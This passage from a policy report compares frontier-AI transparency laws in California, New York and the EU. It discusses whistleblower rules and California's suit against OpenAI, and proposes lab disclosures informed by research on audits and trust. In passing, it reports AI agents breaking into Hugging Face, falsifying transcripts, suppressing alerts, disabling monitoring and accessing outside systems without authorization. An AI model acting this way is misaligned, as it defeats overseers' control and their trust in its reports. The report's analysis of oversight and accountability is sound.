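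| Who checks | State offices receive reports, but no audit is required | A new state office oversees companies, but no audit is required | The EU's AI Office, with outside evaluators in most cases |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for some safety staff | General state law | EU whistleblower directive |

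**California** puts its heaviest duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires them to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, which they can do in a system card. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

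Under the penalty clause in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so the state's Attorney General can enforce what was a voluntary promise. The clause also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is hard to break.

The same clause penalizes materially false or misleading statements, but only those about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The clause would not normally cover a false token count or a misleading reasoning summary. The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A lab that sincerely reported a faulty safety test might have a defense if it could show that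 it had taken reasonable care.

Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of models used inside companies confidential. An earlier California bill included third-party audits. Its author, Scott Wiener, predicted that the audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

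Companies must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody is known to have been injured, might not count. It would qualify if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Some of the agents falsified their transcripts, but lawyers could dispute whether that raised the risk enough.

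The public can't read these reports. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary of anonymized, combined information. That may help legislators see whether incidents are becoming more common, but customers won't be able to use it to compare labs.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The state's law currently does more to collect those claims than to check them, and the report says California still needs to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

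**New York** largely copied California's publication rules but gave its regulator more power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules and will charge the largest developers for its operating costs. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can sue over false statements, but private citizens can't, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

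Illinois has the first U.S. law to require yearly independent audits of whether large frontier developers follow their safety frameworks, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The state will receive the full reports, and the public will get redacted summaries. The audits start in 2028, a year after the law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk takes effect.

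**The European Union** relies less on public disclosure and more on a regulator that can see confidential material. Companies that sign the code's chapter on safety and security agree to give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, their safety framework and a report on each of their riskiest models. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

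Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act also applies to companies that don't sign. The Commission can demand documents, test models and fine a company that answers a request with incorrect or misleading information. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's limit for a single violation. The public still has to trust the AI Office, because most of what the office receives stays confidential.

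AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing a specific safety test into law, but a weaker one against requiring audits, because auditors can change their tests as the technology changes.

The state laws may not last. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers California's and New York's laws prime targets. Congress could also override them.

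### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees can reveal some of what auditors miss, but they may stay silent unless the law protects them. SB 53 bans retaliation against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. It doesn't cover reports to the press.

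Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. If an employee shows that retaliation probably occurred, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions (Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*). Employees can sue over retaliation themselves, but only the Attorney General can enforce the rest of the law (National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

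The law's main weakness is its narrow definition of a covered employee. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may leave out a programmer who notices a disabled monitor. The amendments also removed contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' view that such changes weakened the safeguards. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report suspected violations of the law, so "illusion" is too strong. But employees may be reluctant to risk their careers when their protection depends on how a lawyer reads two statutes.

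The RAISE Act originally protected employees who flag risks and included a third-party review of safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Neither appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's description of the final version's main requirements. New York's general labor law does protect workers, including many contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In the EU, the whistleblower directive has applied to reports of AI Act violations since August 2026, and the code's signatories promise not to retaliate against staff who give information to the AI Office.

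### Consumer law and California's suit against OpenAI

General laws against deceiving customers cover far more of a lab's claims than the new AI laws do. A provider that secretly served a cheaper model or padded its bills could face an ordinary deception case, and nobody would have to show a risk of catastrophe. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has long required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A lab that advertised its model's accuracy without testing it could be breaking the law even if nobody proved the claim false.

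The FTC is investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have harmed consumers through unfair or deceptive practices, according to an unnamed source in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. At the state level, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT in June 2026 and asked for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

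California's November 16 suit against OpenAI is the most direct test so far of a lab's statements about its own safety. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI violated the law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests models. The state also claims that unsafe testing made the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers a community.

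Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

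OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations. The deception claim may depend on details an auditor would also examine, such as exactly what OpenAI promised, when, and what its staff knew at the time.

California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, any profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, because each of a very large number of communications counted as a separate violation. If the court instead counted only the roughly 80 times OpenAI says it lost control of agents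 during testing, the total would be about $200,000 for each defendant.

OpenAI itself gave the Attorney General's office that figure of 80. If labs learn that candor leads to lawsuits, they may look less hard for problems or write less down. But a company shouldn't escape liability for harming others just because it admitted the harm. A law could reduce this conflict by setting lower penalties for incidents a company reports promptly than for those it hides.

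### What companies disclose now, and what labs could add

Most large companies disclose little about how they manage AI. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* checked 1,002 of the largest US-based companies in August 2026 for disclosures on nine issues, such as human oversight and data protection. Nearly half, 498, disclosed nothing on any of them. Only 10 percent had a policy that explicitly addressed preventing harm, deception or manipulation.

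Most of these companies use AI rather than develop frontier models, but the review also included OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta. Only Salesforce disclosed on all nine issues. The most common disclosure, at 26 percent, was that the board oversees AI, which is also the accord's fourth layer. It was the only disclosure that 119 companies made. The review checked whether companies had published a policy, not whether they followed it.

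Frontier labs publish much more than this in their system cards. Five further disclosures would address specific doubts, and labs could make them without waiting for a law.

**Giving vetted researchers the raw reasoning** would let them check whether reasoning summaries leave out important steps. They could write 1,000 prompts of their own, which would avoid exposing customers' data, and compare the full reasoning with each summary. If they found no serious omissions, they could be 95 percent confident that the rate for similar prompts was below about 0.3 percent. The lab would have to pay staff to manage access and would run some risk of a leak that helped rivals distill its models. OpenAI has already accepted that risk with the Hugging Face investigators. Access would also let outsiders run the tests for faithfulness on commercial models, though the disclosure alone would not show whether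 the reasoning was faithful.

**Notice of model changes** would let customers know whether last month's tests still apply. A useful notice would give the date and cover changes to the system prompt, compression and routing, as well as new weights. The lab would face few drawbacks beyond more questions from customers and some hints to competitors about its engineering. But a lab can't announce changes it doesn't know about, such as the bugs that degraded Claude in 2025, so customers would still need to run their own checks.

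**Publishing full evaluation settings** would remove doubts about whether a benchmark comparison is fair. The lab would disclose the harness, tools, effort, budget, number of attempts and graders for every model compared, along with any results it left out. It already has this information, so the main drawback for the lab would be losing some flattering comparisons. It could still keep the test questions private.

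**Incident reports** would help people judge whether a lab has kept problems quiet. PYMNTS reports that AI models broke into organizations' systems during testing and that some of those organizations never noticed, so the public could have learned of those cases only from the labs. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models accessed outside systems without authorization, and Meta has also disclosed an incident. Disclosure can embarrass a lab, lead to lawsuits and risk teaching attackers something useful. Labs should also report how many runs they examined and how they searched them, because otherwise a lab that looks harder for problems will appear more dangerous.

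**Publishable audit findings** would show whether a lab had hidden unfavorable results. A lab could delay details that might expose unfixed weaknesses and still let auditors state what they examined, what it refused to show them and whether its redactions changed the overall impression the findings give. This would take very little effort and would have helped readers of the METR and Redwood review of OpenAI's monitoring.

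### Whether people trust what someone has checked

In Just Capital's August survey of 1,000 adults, 55 percent said that slowing AI development to evaluate models more carefully would increase their trust. People can be wrong about how they would react, so experiments are better evidence. Few experiments have tested how audits of frontier labs affect trust, but research on AI labels and other certifications gives some idea of the likely effect.

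In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people about low-stakes and high-stakes uses of AI and found that a certification label increased their trust and willingness to use the AI. But Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found no general effect in *In Seal We Trust?*, a preregistered experiment. Seals increased trust only among people who trusted the issuing institution. An unknown auditor may therefore do little for a lab's reputation, even if its audits are good.

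More disclosure does not always increase trust. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec studied 103 students in an online course where an algorithm adjusted the marks they received from classmates to produce their grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, but a short explanation of the procedure prevented this. When students also saw the original marks and how the algorithm had changed them, the benefit disappeared. A clear page about what an audit covered might reassure the public more than a 300-page system card, though experts need the longer document.

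Disclosure can also lower trust directly. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) found that people who admitted using AI in their work were trusted less than people who said nothing about it. Admitting to AI use differs from reporting a safety incident, but a lab may also lose trust if it is the only one to disclose its failures. A law that requires every lab to disclose them removes that disadvantage.

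People also find it hard to judge how good a check is. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2011) found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. This was because TRUSTe didn't check sites thoroughly and dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. The FTC later accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised, and the company paid $200,000 to settle.

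Disclosing an auditor's conflict of interest may not offset its effects. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had a better view. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate.

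Changing who chooses and pays the auditor worked much better in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected a group of plants, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.
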